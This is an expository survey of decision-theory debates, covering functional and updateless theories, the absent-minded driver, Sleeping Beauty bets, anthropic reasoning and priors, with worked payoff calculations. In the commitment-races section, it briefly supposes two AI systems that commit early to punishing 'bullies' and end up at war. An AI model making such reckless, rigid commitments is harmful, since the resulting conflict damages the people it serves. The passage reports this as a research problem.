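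Some of MacAskill's other objections concern what counts as a prediction of the agent's choice. A predictor might know only that the agent is Scottish and that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Such a predictor isn't running anything like the agent's decision procedure, so the functional theory seems to recommend taking both boxes, which undercuts its original appeal. It is also unclear when two machines run the same procedure. A foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't may be computing something else or only using the sign differently. Demski agrees that the theory lacks an account of this, though he thinks its rivals will eventually need one as well. But in Bomb the prediction follows the agent's plan by stipulation, so solving these problems wouldn't settle whether to take Left.

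### Which agents do better

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that their theory is better because agents that follow it get more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on which cases we count. If two agents face the same blackmailer, the one that pays does better, and the one that refuses comes out ahead only if we also count how often each is threatened. Schwarz and Demski each propose a measure that favours their own theory. Schwarz would compare theories across many decision problems without asking how the agents got into them, while Demski would average over everything that the prior allowed, including the cases in which no threat arrives.

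Schwarz also describes a case, Procreation, in which the functional theory seems to do badly even over a lifetime. An agent knows that having a child would make it miserable. Its father probably faced the same choice and followed the same theory, so if the theory advised against having children, the agent might not exist. Suppose a childless life is worth 50 to the agent, life with a child 10 and never existing 0, and that the father's choice always matched what the theory advises. An agent following the functional theory then compares 10 with 0 and has the child, while a causal agent in the same position compares 10 with 50 and doesn't. A defender can reply that the agent exists because of this advice, but must then count people who were never born among those the opposite advice would harm.

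Another way to make agents resist blackmail is to change what they care about. Schwarz would build a causal agent with enough pride to prefer ruining the blackmailer along with itself. If the agent values exposing the blackmailer at more than 999, refusing is the best act even after the threat arrives, so the agent needs neither a lock nor a fixed plan. This won't help in Bomb unless the agent cares about something more than staying alive.

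### Plans and acts as separate questions

MacAskill proposes a way to reconcile functional decision theory with its supposed rivals. A theory has to specify whether it evaluates acts, rules, characters or ways of deciding. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which way of deciding would serve an agent best over its life, while causal and evidential decision theory are about which act is right. He concludes that functional decision theory is "not playing the same game" as the other two.

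MacAskill's alternative, which he calls Global CDT, applies causal decision theory separately to acts, characters and ways of deciding. In each case, the right option is the one that brings about the most expected utility. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The right act there may be to betray, while the right character may be a cooperative one, because other people can often tell what someone's character is. MacAskill adds that the best way of deciding depends on what the world is like. For example, nobody should want a child to follow functional decision theory in a country that burns its followers at the stake. And since people can't calculate expected utilities all the time, the best procedure for a person will mostly consist of rules of thumb.

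Under the peace, taking Right in Bomb is the rational act, but someone who would take Left has the better disposition, at least if they acquired it before the prediction. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran takes a similar view in a comment on Schmied's post. He thinks causal theories are right about acts and functional theories are right about algorithms, and that Newcomb problems show that the rational algorithm needn't produce the rational act. He compares this to the conflict between judging single acts by their consequences and judging rules by theirs.

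Others think only one of the questions belongs to decision theory. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), says decision theories are about which decisions are sensible, not which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. A commenter objected that this settles the argument by definition.

### Problems that an agent can be put into

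Demski's *Coherent Care* rejects this reconciliation. It distinguishes three purposes for decision theory: giving good advice, designing agents that choose well, and understanding the agents we find in nature. For an adviser, a decision problem is a *decision-point*, which consists of an agent's current beliefs and values and the acts available to it. For a designer, a decision procedure is a function from decision-points to acts, and a decision problem is a function from whole procedures to worlds, possibly with some randomness. The resulting world can depend on the acts the procedure returns at several decision-points, as it does when a predictor is involved, but not on the procedure's source code.

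Under this definition, some familiar problems don't fit some agents. In one, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Suppose that half of all people have the lesion, including 90 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers. If everyone were a causal agent that enjoyed smoking, they would all smoke, and only half of the smokers would have the lesion. A causal agent that knows how it chooses therefore can't believe that the 90 per cent figure applies to it. It seems unfair to judge a procedure by what it does after someone has given it false beliefs, so Demski looks for a condition that rules this out and finds two.

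In an observation-calibrated problem, each consultation comes with an observation, and the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities given that observation, with the agent's procedure in place. The predictor may ask what the agent would do after an observation that never occurs. In a subjective-state-calibrated problem, the agent's beliefs must match the frequencies over all the occasions when it holds them, including those the predictor only imagines.

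Under the first condition, the agent in Bomb can be certain that there is a bomb, since there is one in every case in which the observation is true. Under the second, it can't be certain, because the predictor always consults it about an imagined bomb. If the agent would take Right, it then almost always meets a real bomb too, so only about half of the bombs it seems to see are real. If it would take Left, almost none of them are. Guaranteed Payoffs therefore doesn't apply under the second condition, whichever option the agent would take, because the agent isn't certain what is in the box.

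Under the first condition, updateless choice is optimal when judged by average results. An agent that updates will be sure that the bomb is there, take Right, and do worse on average. The second condition favours updating, because it requires the agent to have whatever information it needs to choose well from its present beliefs. Demski leans towards the first condition because it seems to cover more problems, though he says he could come to think the two equally general.

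He admits that this has a drawback. The problem gives the procedure a decision-point but not a prior, and an updateless agent can't work out its plan without a prior. Suppose the coin in the counterfactual mugging has one chance in 1,000 of landing tails. By the prior, paying is then worth 0.999 × (−100) + 0.001 × 10,000 = −89.9, so an updateless agent should refuse, whereas with a fair coin it should pay. After heads, the agent is certain of heads in both cases and can't recover the prior from that certainty. Causal and evidential agents refuse in both cases and don't need to know the prior. Each observation-calibrated problem has a best updateless procedure, but no single procedure is best for all of them.

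David Lewis had argued against restrictions like calibration on the grounds that we can reasonably ask what an agent should choose if it is only partly rational and doesn't know its own habits. An adviser has to answer that question, while a designer can reply that nobody builds flaws into an agent on purpose. But a supporter of the peace can accept everything Demski says about design, including that updateless procedures get the best average results, and still ask which box to take now. Demski's definition assumes that procedures are what we should evaluate, so it can't prove that evaluating acts is a mistake.

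His argument from nature is a stronger objection to this compromise. What we call an agent is a collection of decisions that serve a common purpose. If the best advice for each decision sets it against the others, it isn't good advice for the agent as a whole. On MacAskill's theory, the disposition to take Left is good but the act that comes from it is wrong, which divides the agent in this way. However, Demski doesn't think that a common purpose always requires following the prior. An agent may care about its wealth only in the real world, and be unsure which world that is until the coin lands. It can then refuse the mugger without working against itself, because it has learned from the coin which world it cares about. Demski hasn't fully worked out this idea.

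### A theory of what to commit to

Schmied would settle the dispute differently, by separating decision theory from commitment theory. Suppose a near-perfect predictor can blackmail an agent by demanding 100 to keep a secret, but would do so only if he predicted that the agent would pay. Everybody agrees that the agent should bind itself in advance to refuse, if it can. Since there are many situations of this kind, Schmied suggests a single "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Commitment theory would study what this covers, and so when to make one's later self act irrationally, while decision theory would still be the study of which acts are rational.

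An agent that has made the commitment pays the driver who rescued it from the desert, refuses the blackmailer and takes Left in Bomb. Schmied keeps the functional theory's recommendations but drops the claims many people find hardest to believe, such as that burning to death is rational or that the agent can affect what a dead predictor did. The agent takes Left out of something like loyalty to its earlier self. Schmied thinks people can commit like this, much as someone can decide in the evening to get up early and then do it. It is an open question whether anyone could go through with it in Bomb.

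Schmied says that making the commitment is good by definition, but this isn't true for a causal agent. The predictor in Bomb died long ago, so a commitment made today can't affect whether the bomb is in the box, and a promise to take Left can only do harm. The causal agent would therefore make a narrower commitment that covers only future predictions. The causal agent discussed earlier declined a lock for the same reason, once the predictor had copied the agent. Schmied considers the problem harmless for humans, since nobody has predicted them accurately enough for it to matter. That may well be true, but Bomb assumes a predictor who is accurate enough.

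Timing causes a second difficulty. A commenter pointed out that the great commitment would make an agent updateless only about what it learns after making it. Someone who first thinks about commitments while looking at the bomb hasn't made any, so they are in the same position as a resolute agent without a plan.

Schmied doesn't think the proposal ultimately succeeds. If the agent asks why taking Left is correct, and not just something it has trained itself to do, the answer will involve claims about changing the past, alternative realities or what computations are. Schmied believes that commitment theory can postpone those questions but nobody can avoid them, and that the original updateless view is closer to the truth. Dai objected to giving up the word "rational" before ruling out a simpler theory, on which an agent should always do what is rational and never needs to make itself irrational.

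### Theories that recommend their own replacement

A sophisticated agent refuses to pay the counterfactual mugger, but it is still dynamically consistent, as the decision theorist Sylvester Kollin pointed out in an exchange with Dai. Dai suggested a different test, which he called self-endorsement. An agent passes if it would keep its decision theory even when it could switch to any other. The sophisticated agent fails, because before the coin falls, paying has the higher expected value, so it would turn itself into an agent that pays.

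Kollin noted that philosophers have a similar test. In 2023, Richard Pettigrew called a decision theory self-recommending if, by its own standards, it is a permissible theory to use. Skyrms and Meacham had discussed the idea earlier. Under Meacham's "cohesive" theory, an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do. Schmied considers Meacham's theory the closest academic relative of the functional theory, and notes that it implies that taking Left in Bomb is rational. Kollin agreed that sophisticated choice might undermine itself, but thought this could depend on how one interprets it, and said the same of resolute choice. He also warned that defining a stable theory as one that never needs commitments assumes what we wanted to show.

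Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, prove that an agent using version 1.1 of updateless decision theory never strictly prefers to modify itself. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that a plan's expected utility depends only on the behaviour it leads to. For any plan in which the agent rewrites part of itself, there is another in which it only pretends to, and later chooses to do whatever the rewriting would have forced it to do. Both plans lead to the same behaviour, so by fairness they have the same expected utility. The plan with the rewriting therefore can't be strictly better than every plan without it.

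Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent chooses its whole plan in one calculation. No earlier self ever has to trust a later one, and a realistic agent couldn't do all its thinking at once. They also prove a theorem for version 1.0, which decides about one observation at a time, but they have to assume that the agent never gets stuck in a plan like choosing 10 on both heads and tails when it could have chosen 20 on both. They call this assumption unjustifiable, since it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

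Demski and colleagues regard a theory that recommends switching to another as "in some sense inconsistent". But any theory will recommend a switch if someone punishes its followers, so their theorem needs the fairness assumption. The two sides disagree about what is fair. *On Functional Decision Theory* points out that causal theorists don't accept Newcomb's problem as fair, because the result depends partly on what is already in the box. Never recommending a switch doesn't prove much either, since an agent that stubbornly ranked its present theory above all others would never recommend one, however badly it chose.

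MacAskill's distinction between a standard and a procedure gives a causal theorist another answer. In chess, the standard of success is checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows good rules of thumb. Similarly, causal decision theory may be the correct standard for judging acts and still imply that agents should decide in some other way. This defence seems sound for a theory of right acts, but it is less help to an agent that has to live by the theory, because changing oneself is another form of binding and may cost something. If it does, an agent that changes before meeting the mugger does worse in every state than one that was updateless from the start, as did the agent that bought a lock.

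## Agents that forget or cannot tell where they are

The proof that recomputing is safe doesn't cover an agent that can't tell two points in the tree apart. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, gave the standard example. A man sits in a bar planning his drive home along a road with two exits. Leaving at the first exit gets him 0, leaving at the second gets him 4, and driving past both gets him 1. The exits look alike, and he is so absent-minded that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

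Suppose he continues with probability *p* at each exit he reaches. He then leaves at the second exit with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and drives past both with probability *p*², so the plan is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The expected payoff is highest when 4 − 6*p* = 0, so the best ex ante plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1 and always leaving is worth 0.

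Now he reaches an exit and works out his plan again. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so three in every five exits he comes to are first exits. He therefore gives 3/5 to this being the first. If he supposes that he is now setting *p* for this exit and any later one, his expected payoff is

3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*) = 1.6 + 1.2*p* − 1.8*p*².

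His old plan scores 1.6 on this formula, but continuing with probability 1/3 scores 1.8, so he switches. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 at both exits averages only 1. By recalculating, he has lost a quarter of the plan's value, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an exit.

The switch also makes his belief out of date. If he continues with probability 1/3, he should assign probability 3/4 to being at the first exit, and repeating the calculation with that belief gives a best probability of continuing of 1/2. If he keeps recalculating, he settles on continuing with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19.

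### Changing one choice or both

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. In their view, a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there. He isn't at the other exit, so he has to take his behaviour there as given. If he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, his options compare as follows:

| | This is the first exit (3/5) | This is the second exit (2/5) | Expected payoff |
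|---|---|---|---|
| Leave now | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue now | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

The 2 is his expected payoff at the second exit, 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1. Leaving and continuing are equally good, so he has no reason to drop his plan.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein answer critics who assume that if the driver changes his mind at one exit, this tells him nothing about what he will do at the next. They accept that this is a plausible way to reason, but not that it is the only one, and ask why he should reason this way when he will face identical circumstances at the next exit. They object similarly to Itzhak Gilboa, who treats the driver as two agents, each taking the other's behaviour as given. Gilboa's game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, which no absent-minded driver can achieve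 alone.

They also think the paradox is strongest if the driver can't randomise. His best plan is then to continue at every exit, which gives a payoff of 1. But if that is his plan, he is equally likely to be at either exit, so leaving now has an expected payoff of 2. If he expects to leave at every exit, he can be sure this is the first one, and continuing would get him 4. So he can't settle on either plan, even when he treats his choice at the other exit as fixed.

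### Pairing beliefs with a decision rule

The driver's belief that he is probably at the first exit is a belief about his own location. Philosophers usually discuss such beliefs through the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Halfers say 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake. Thirders say 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of her wakings would follow heads.

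A thirder gives each location a probability proportional to the number of times the agent expects to be there, which is how the driver arrived at 3/5. A halfer keeps the prior probability of each complete trip and divides it equally among the exits reached on that trip. One trip in three ends at the first exit, and the other two pass through both exits, so a halfer gives probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3 to being at the first exit.

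Whether the driver does well depends on how he combines one of these rules with a rule for choosing acts. A causal agent compares its present options while holding its choice at the other exit fixed. An evidential agent treats a change in its present choice as evidence that it makes the same change at the other exit.

| Beliefs about location | Rule for acts | Continues with probability | Value by the prior |
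|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | causal | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| Halfer | evidential | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| Halfer | causal | 0.74 | 1.316 |
| Thirder | evidential | 0.53 | 1.275 |

The driver uses the same way of choosing twice on trips that pass both exits, and his calculation must account for this exactly once. A causal thirder accounts for it by giving those trips extra probability, and an evidential halfer by supposing that his choice holds at both exits. An evidential thirder does both, which gives those trips too much weight, and a causal halfer does neither.

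Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the causal thirder's result holds generally. Suppose an agent makes some act slightly more likely at all the points it can't tell apart. The change in the plan's value, calculated from the prior, is the sum over those points of the gain from doing the act once there times the expected number of visits. A thirder's probabilities for being at each point are proportional to the expected visits, so an act looks better than the plan only if a small shift towards it would improve the plan. No small shift improves the ex ante best plan. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) also pairs causal decision theory with a compatible rule for beliefs when an agent may pass the same point twice, and notes that a team game can be treated as the problem of a single forgetful agent.

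A plan is *ratifiable* if an agent that expects to follow it sees no better act at any point. By the theorem, the best plan is ratifiable for a causal thirder, but other plans may be too. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that the value the driver places on his trip rises from 4/3 in the bar to 1.6 as soon as he reaches an exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) observed more generally in *The Forgetful Passenger* that an absent-minded person's probabilities may change without any new information.

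Suppose someone waits at each exit and offers the driver 1.5 to end the trip there. If he expects to refuse and follow his old plan, he values refusing at 1.6, so he refuses and averages 4/3. If he expects to accept, he knows he is at the first exit, where leaving is worth 0 and continuing is worth 1.5, because he would accept the offer at the next exit. Accepting is therefore also ratifiable, and it is the better plan. A causal thirder could settle on either plan, while an updateless driver compares 1.5 with 4/3 and accepts.

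### Bets against Sleeping Beauty

Beauty can face a guaranteed loss if she pairs her credence with the wrong decision theory. Briggs (2010) argued that causal thirders and evidential halfers avoid Dutch books in the original Sleeping Beauty problem, but causal halfers and evidential thirders don't. In the bets that illustrate this, Beauty gets one offer on Sunday and another each time she wakes.

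| Beauty's approach | Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal halfer | Sunday, on tails | −15 | +15 |
| | Each waking, on heads | +10 | −10, twice |
| | Total | −5 | −5 |
| Evidential thirder | Sunday, on heads | +15 | −15 |
| | Each waking, on tails | −20 | +5, twice |
| | Total | −5 | −5 |

The Sunday bets are fair at even odds. When a causal halfer wakes, she considers the bet on heads by itself and thinks she is as likely to win 10 as to lose 10, so she considers it fair. An evidential thirder reasons that if she takes the bet on tails now, she takes it at every waking. She values it at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0, so she also considers it fair. Causal thirders and evidential halfers would turn down both waking bets.

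The bettor doesn't need to know how the coin landed, because he makes the same offer at every waking. As with Skyrms's bettor, refusing the first bet wouldn't help Beauty much, because by Sunday's odds the waking bets alone cost her 5 on average.

Vincent Conitzer argued in 2015 that evidential agents are open to a Dutch book even if they are halfers. His argument uses a variant of the problem and requires Beauty's act to be evidence of what she does when she has different but symmetrical information. For instance, suppose that after heads a second coin decides whether Beauty wakes in a white room or a black one, and after tails she wakes once in each. When she wakes in the white room, she can rule out heads with a black room. If she leaves her other odds unchanged, her probability for heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If she also takes her choice in the white room as evidence of her choice in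 the black one, she values the waking bet on tails as the evidential thirder did, and the same two bets cost her 5. A causal thirder in the white room also gives heads 1/3, but she refuses the waking bet because she counts only one win of 5.

### Treating a prediction as a copy of oneself

If the right beliefs about location can rescue the driver, perhaps they can also rescue a causal agent that faces a predictor. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examine how far this idea goes. (CDT is causal decision theory, and anthropics is the study of beliefs about one's own location and existence.)

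In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might predict an agent's choice by simulating it. An agent facing the boxes then can't tell whether it is real or simulated. If it is simulated, leaving box A causes the predictor to put 1,000,000 in box B, and if it is real, leaving A costs 1,000. An agent that thinks these are equally likely expects to gain 499,500 by leaving A, so purely causal reasoning leads it to leave A.

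An agent who might be the predictor's simulation needs a thirder's beliefs to reliably make the choice that is best by the prior. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, fills B at random after heads, and simulates the agent only after tails. The predictor is then right 75 per cent of the time. If box A holds 400,000, leaving it is worth 750,000 by the prior and taking both boxes is worth 650,000. A thirder gives 1/3 to being the simulation and expects to gain about 66,667 by leaving A. A halfer gives it 1/4 and expects to lose 50,000 by leaving A, so takes both boxes.

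Cooper and colleagues extend this to cases in which nobody runs a simulation. They call anything whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy a dependant, and describe each dependant by a function from the agent's probabilities to its own. In their main example, two similar sisters, Dorothea and Theodora, face a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora chooses twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she betrays, 2 if both betray and 0 if only Theodora betrays. She believes that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

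Dorothea would get this formula if Theodora ran three simulations of her before each choice and followed the majority with probability 5/6. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea would assign probability 1/7 to being the real one. With these beliefs, causal reasoning makes three plans ratifiable.

| Dorothea cooperates with probability | Value by the prior |
|---|---|
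| 0.88 | 2.19 |
| 0 | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | 1.68 |

The best plan is to cooperate with probability 0.88, and the worst is to do so with probability 0.36. Small shifts from the worst plan make almost no difference, so a causal agent that expects to follow it sees nothing to gain by changing.

An exact model of this kind exists only for certain polynomials, but Cooper and colleagues show that enough simulations can approximate any continuous dependence. If the dependence is also differentiable, the agent doesn't need simulations. It gives each dependant a weight based on how strongly the dependant responds to small changes in the agent's policy, and multiplies this by the number of choices the dependant can expect to make. Every ex ante best plan is then ratifiable. To set these weights, the agent has to know how each prediction varies with its policy, as an updateless agent does.

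### Where beliefs about location can't help

Cooper and colleagues also prove that this approach has a limit. An agent has a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor poisoned it if she foresaw any chance, however small, that the agent would drink. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to the agent, drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, and not drinking is worth 0. The best plan is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this plan can infer that the wine is safe, so drinking would gain it 1. If it is inside the prediction, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink either way. So if it gives any probability to being real, it prefers to drink, and the best plan isn't ratifiable.

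The theorem covers every theory of location beliefs that is "faithful" and not "fanciful". Under a faithful theory, the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of itself that may exist, and thinks that choosing an act makes that copy more likely to do it. A theory is fanciful if the agent gives some probability to situations that its own policy rules out. For example, a fanciful agent could leave the wine alone because it gives a probability of more than 1/101 to the wine being poisoned, even though its plan never to drink guarantees that the wine isn't poisoned.

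This case requires a predictor who can distinguish a zero chance of drinking from a tiny one, perhaps by reading the agent's program instead of running it. If she runs only one simulation and poisons the wine when the simulated agent drinks, the chance of poison rises continuously with the chance of drinking. The best plan is then to drink with probability 1/202, and a causal thirder can ratify it.

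Another of their counterexamples works with a less perceptive predictor. An agent can pay 1 to open one of two boxes, or decline. A predictor simulates the agent and puts 3 in the box that the simulation didn't choose, or in a random box if the simulation declined. Suppose the agent and its simulation can't randomise independently, so they always do the same thing. An agent that pays then always opens an empty box, so the best plan is to decline. But an agent that expects to decline thinks each box has an even chance of holding 3, so if it is real, it expects to gain 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 by opening one. Cooper and colleagues show that the agent will prefer to pay whatever it expects to choose, as long as it gives some probability to being real and learns nothing about the simulation's choice from its own existence. It therefore pays and loses 1 for certain.

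An agent that relies on beliefs about its location instead of updateless choice also needs some strange beliefs. To pay the counterfactual mugger, a causal agent that has seen heads must think it may be inside a prediction made after the coin landed tails. If it gives this probability 1/2, paying has the same expected value as under the prior. But it then can't treat seeing heads as proof that the real coin landed heads. It must also care about money that only the real agent would receive, which a selfish agent in a simulation might not.

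Even with those beliefs, the agent may settle on the wrong ratifiable plan. For example, in the game that pays 10 or 20 for matching answers, choosing 10 on both heads and tails is ratifiable. To see that choosing 20 on both is better, the agent must compare the two plans using the prior, which is the calculation that beliefs about location were supposed to replace.

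## Choosing the prior and what the plan may respond to

An updateless agent compares whole plans by its prior, so its choices are only as good as that prior. It pays the counterfactual mugger 100 on heads if its prior probability of tails, which would have brought it 10,000, is above 1/101. An agent that started with 1/100 therefore pays and one that started with 1/102 refuses, though both see heads. Witnesses and photographs won't change either agent's choice, because they only confirm that the coin landed heads, and each plan already covers that case. If the coin was fair, the second agent has passed up a plan with an expected value of 4,950, and nothing it sees now will lead it to pay.

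### An updateless agent still learns

Updateless agents can make plans that respond to whatever they learn, as with the choice of sandwich. They know as much as any other agent, but they react to news in the way they would have wanted to before it came. They would accept a loss to stay ignorant only if somebody penalised them for knowing.

Suppose half of all muggers use a fair coin and half use a two-headed coin, and the agent can inspect the coin before deciding whether to pay. One kind of predictor rewards agents that would pay if they found a fair coin. A stricter kind rewards only agents that would pay whichever coin they found.

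| Plan | Ordinary predictor | Strict predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Pay whichever coin it is | 2,425 | 2,425 |
| Pay only if the coin is fair | 2,475 | −25 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 |

An agent that learns the coin has two heads keeps its 100 if the predictor is the ordinary one. It still pays if the predictor is the strict one, because a plan that made an exception for a two-headed coin would have lost the reward.

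### Broad priors

In problems like these, the probabilities are given. A real agent has to learn which problem it faces, so it needs a broad prior, which gives some probability to a great many possible worlds, including very strange ones. Demski (2024) argues in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* that updateless choice handles such priors badly. He imagines a Lizard World whose inhabitants reward agents for planning to choose by their latest beliefs, even when they are on Earth.

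Suppose an agent's prior gives Lizard World a probability of 1 per cent, and the lizards' reward is worth 1,000,000. The plan to pay muggers on Earth is worth 0.99 × 4,950, or about 4,900, and the plan to refuse them is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. The agent therefore refuses, and keeps refusing no matter how many years it spends on Earth without meeting a lizard.

A commenter objected that ordinary agents, which do update, have the same trouble and may avoid apples all their lives because they believe a god will reward them after death. Demski answered that evidence can at least weaken that belief, whereas for the updateless agent only the lizards' prior probability matters. Another commenter suggested that for every world that rewards some behaviour there may be one that punishes it, so the effects cancel out. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem but doubted that everything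 cancels.

In his other example, the mugger returns every week and asks for another 100, citing the same coin toss. By the prior, each payment is as good a bet as the first, so an updateless agent pays forever. Demski suspects that many people who would pay once would feel foolish by the hundredth week. Some of his readers didn't, and one saw no difference from a single mugging with a recurring payment. He describes a compromise called Eventual Learning, in which the agent chooses updatelessly from a prior that lags behind its evidence but keeps catching up. If the lag is ten weeks, the agent pays ten times and then stops. If the mugger tosses a new coin every week, the agent always pays, because it hasn't yet updated on the latest toss.

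The drawback of this compromise is that the agent would like, at the outset, to bind itself to keep paying, because every further week of paying then looks worth 4,950. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning, only that a reason found in the prior isn't necessarily a good one. Demski and colleagues prove that an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, but this doesn't help here because the agent in the proof judges every modification by the same prior.

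### When responding well invites exploitation

Even with a sensible prior, it is hard to decide which acts should depend on which information. In the game of Chicken, each of two players chooses either Hawk (driving straight on) or Dove (swerving).

| | She plays Dove | She plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| The agent plays Dove | 2 each | 1 for the agent, 3 for her |
| The agent plays Hawk | 3 for the agent, 1 for her | −10 each |

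Macé, Clifton and SMK (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, discuss a version in which the other player moves first and the agent sees her move. She may be a predictor, who foresees the agent's plan and picks her best reply to it, or what they call "crazy", which means she always plays Hawk. With the payoffs above, the agent's two main plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Against a predictor | Against a crazy player |
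|---|---|---|
| Play Hawk whatever she does | 3 | −10 |
| Play the best reply to her move | 1 | 1 |

The second plan avoids every crash, but a predictor knows that the agent will swerve if she plays Hawk, so she plays Hawk. Compared with this plan, always playing Hawk gets the agent 2 more against a predictor and 11 less against a crazy player. If the probability that she is crazy is *c*, always playing Hawk has an expected payoff of 3 − 13*c*. This is higher than the second plan's payoff of 1 when *c* is below 2/13, or about 15 per cent.

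An agent that starts with *c* = 0.1 will therefore ignore her move, and one that starts with *c* = 0.2 will respond to it. Both are updateless, and no rule independent of their beliefs can determine which is right. Gathering evidence about her first doesn't solve this problem. If the agent would swerve once it was convinced that she was crazy, a predictor who could fake the signs of craziness would fake them. Learning everything before deciding which facts to act on doesn't help either. If that decision depends on the facts, others can exploit the dependence. If it doesn't, the agent is still choosing from its prior.

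A commenter on Demski's LessWrong essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* concludes that no general test separates safe updates from unsafe ones, and would rather study which kinds of learning are safe in our world. Demski replied that an agent that meets many such problems can respond in some and stand firm in others. That is true and may be the best anyone can do, but in each problem the agent still gives up one advantage for the other.

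### Commitment races

The trade-off gets worse when both players can commit. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their situation came about. Such an agent gives in to any credible commitment, so each player gains by committing first. Being first depends on how little an agent has learned about the other when it commits, not necessarily on timing, because an agent can't yield to a commitment it hasn't yet discovered. Each player therefore has a reason to commit before thinking very much.

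Suppose two players must commit to Hawk or Dove without any information about each other. If one expects the other to play Dove with probability *p*, committing to Hawk is worth 3*p* − 10(1 − *p*) and committing to Dove is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Hawk is better when *p* is above 11/12. A player who puts *p* at 95 per cent expects 2.35 from Hawk and 1.95 from Dove, so it commits to Hawk. If both players have this prior, both commit to Hawk and get −10 each, though each chose the best plan by its own prior. Thinking a little more about the other player might have corrected the prior, but each player had a reason not to do so.

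A player can make such commitments unprofitable without always fighting back. If it responds to a committed Hawk by playing Hawk with probability slightly above 1/13, the other player expects slightly less than 3 × 12/13 − 10 × 1/13 = 2, which is what each would get if both played Dove. An opponent who foresees this has nothing to gain from committing to Hawk. The policy does badly against an opponent who commits without foreseeing it, because the player then averages about 0.15, whereas always playing Dove would have earned 1.

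The players also have to agree on what counts as a fair result. In this game two Doves are an obvious standard, but most bargains offer several. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit early to punishing bullies. They use different formulas for a fair split, so each takes the other's reasonable demand for bullying, and they end up at war. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) was originally more optimistic about artificial superintelligence (ASI). It proposed that a player can resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Much of the claim has since been withdrawn because of a potentially fatal flaw, and the paper now argues only that the proposal could stop a small conflict between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

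### Facts that the agent can compute

Thinking about an opponent isn't the same as observing her, so it is unclear whether an updateless agent should also disregard what it has worked out for itself. Suppose the mugger uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin. He asks for 100 if the digit is even, and gives 10,000 if it is odd and he predicted that the agent would pay if it were even. Before calculating the digit, the agent considers odd and even equally likely, so the plan to pay has an expected value of 4,950. The agent then calculates the digit and finds that it is even. If it treats this result like a coin toss, it pays 100 because of what it would have received had the digit been odd, even though that is mathematically impossible.

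An agent with a prior over mathematical facts needs probabilities for statements it can't yet prove. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a computable procedure that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including unproved conjectures and the results of long computations, and refines these probabilities over time. An updateless agent would have to pick one stage of this procedure as its prior. At a very early stage, it knows so little mathematics that it may badly misjudge what its plans lead to, but at a late stage it has already computed the digit. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an attempt to build an agent that is updateless about computation. The attempt failed because the resulting agent was updateless about which logical theory it was in, and uncertainty about which axioms hold is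 different from uncertainty about what a given program will output.

A simpler policy is to choose from the prior over observations but update on the results of computation. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* recommends this, describing it as relying on the prior about physics while learning about logic. The agent still pays the driver who rescued it from the desert and leaves box A behind, and it never has to act on mathematics it knows to be false. It also has no reason to fear its own thoughts, so it should have less reason to rush into commitments. The policy loses money to muggers who use digits of π, but such muggers seem rare, and an agent that expects to meet one can bind itself in advance.

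One objection is that the line between observing and computing isn't sharp. An agent that reads a digit off a calculator's screen observes something and learns a mathematical fact at the same time. W. V. Quine argued more generally that we can't neatly divide truths into those that rest on meaning and logic and those that rest on experience. Perhaps agents could settle on a workable boundary anyway.

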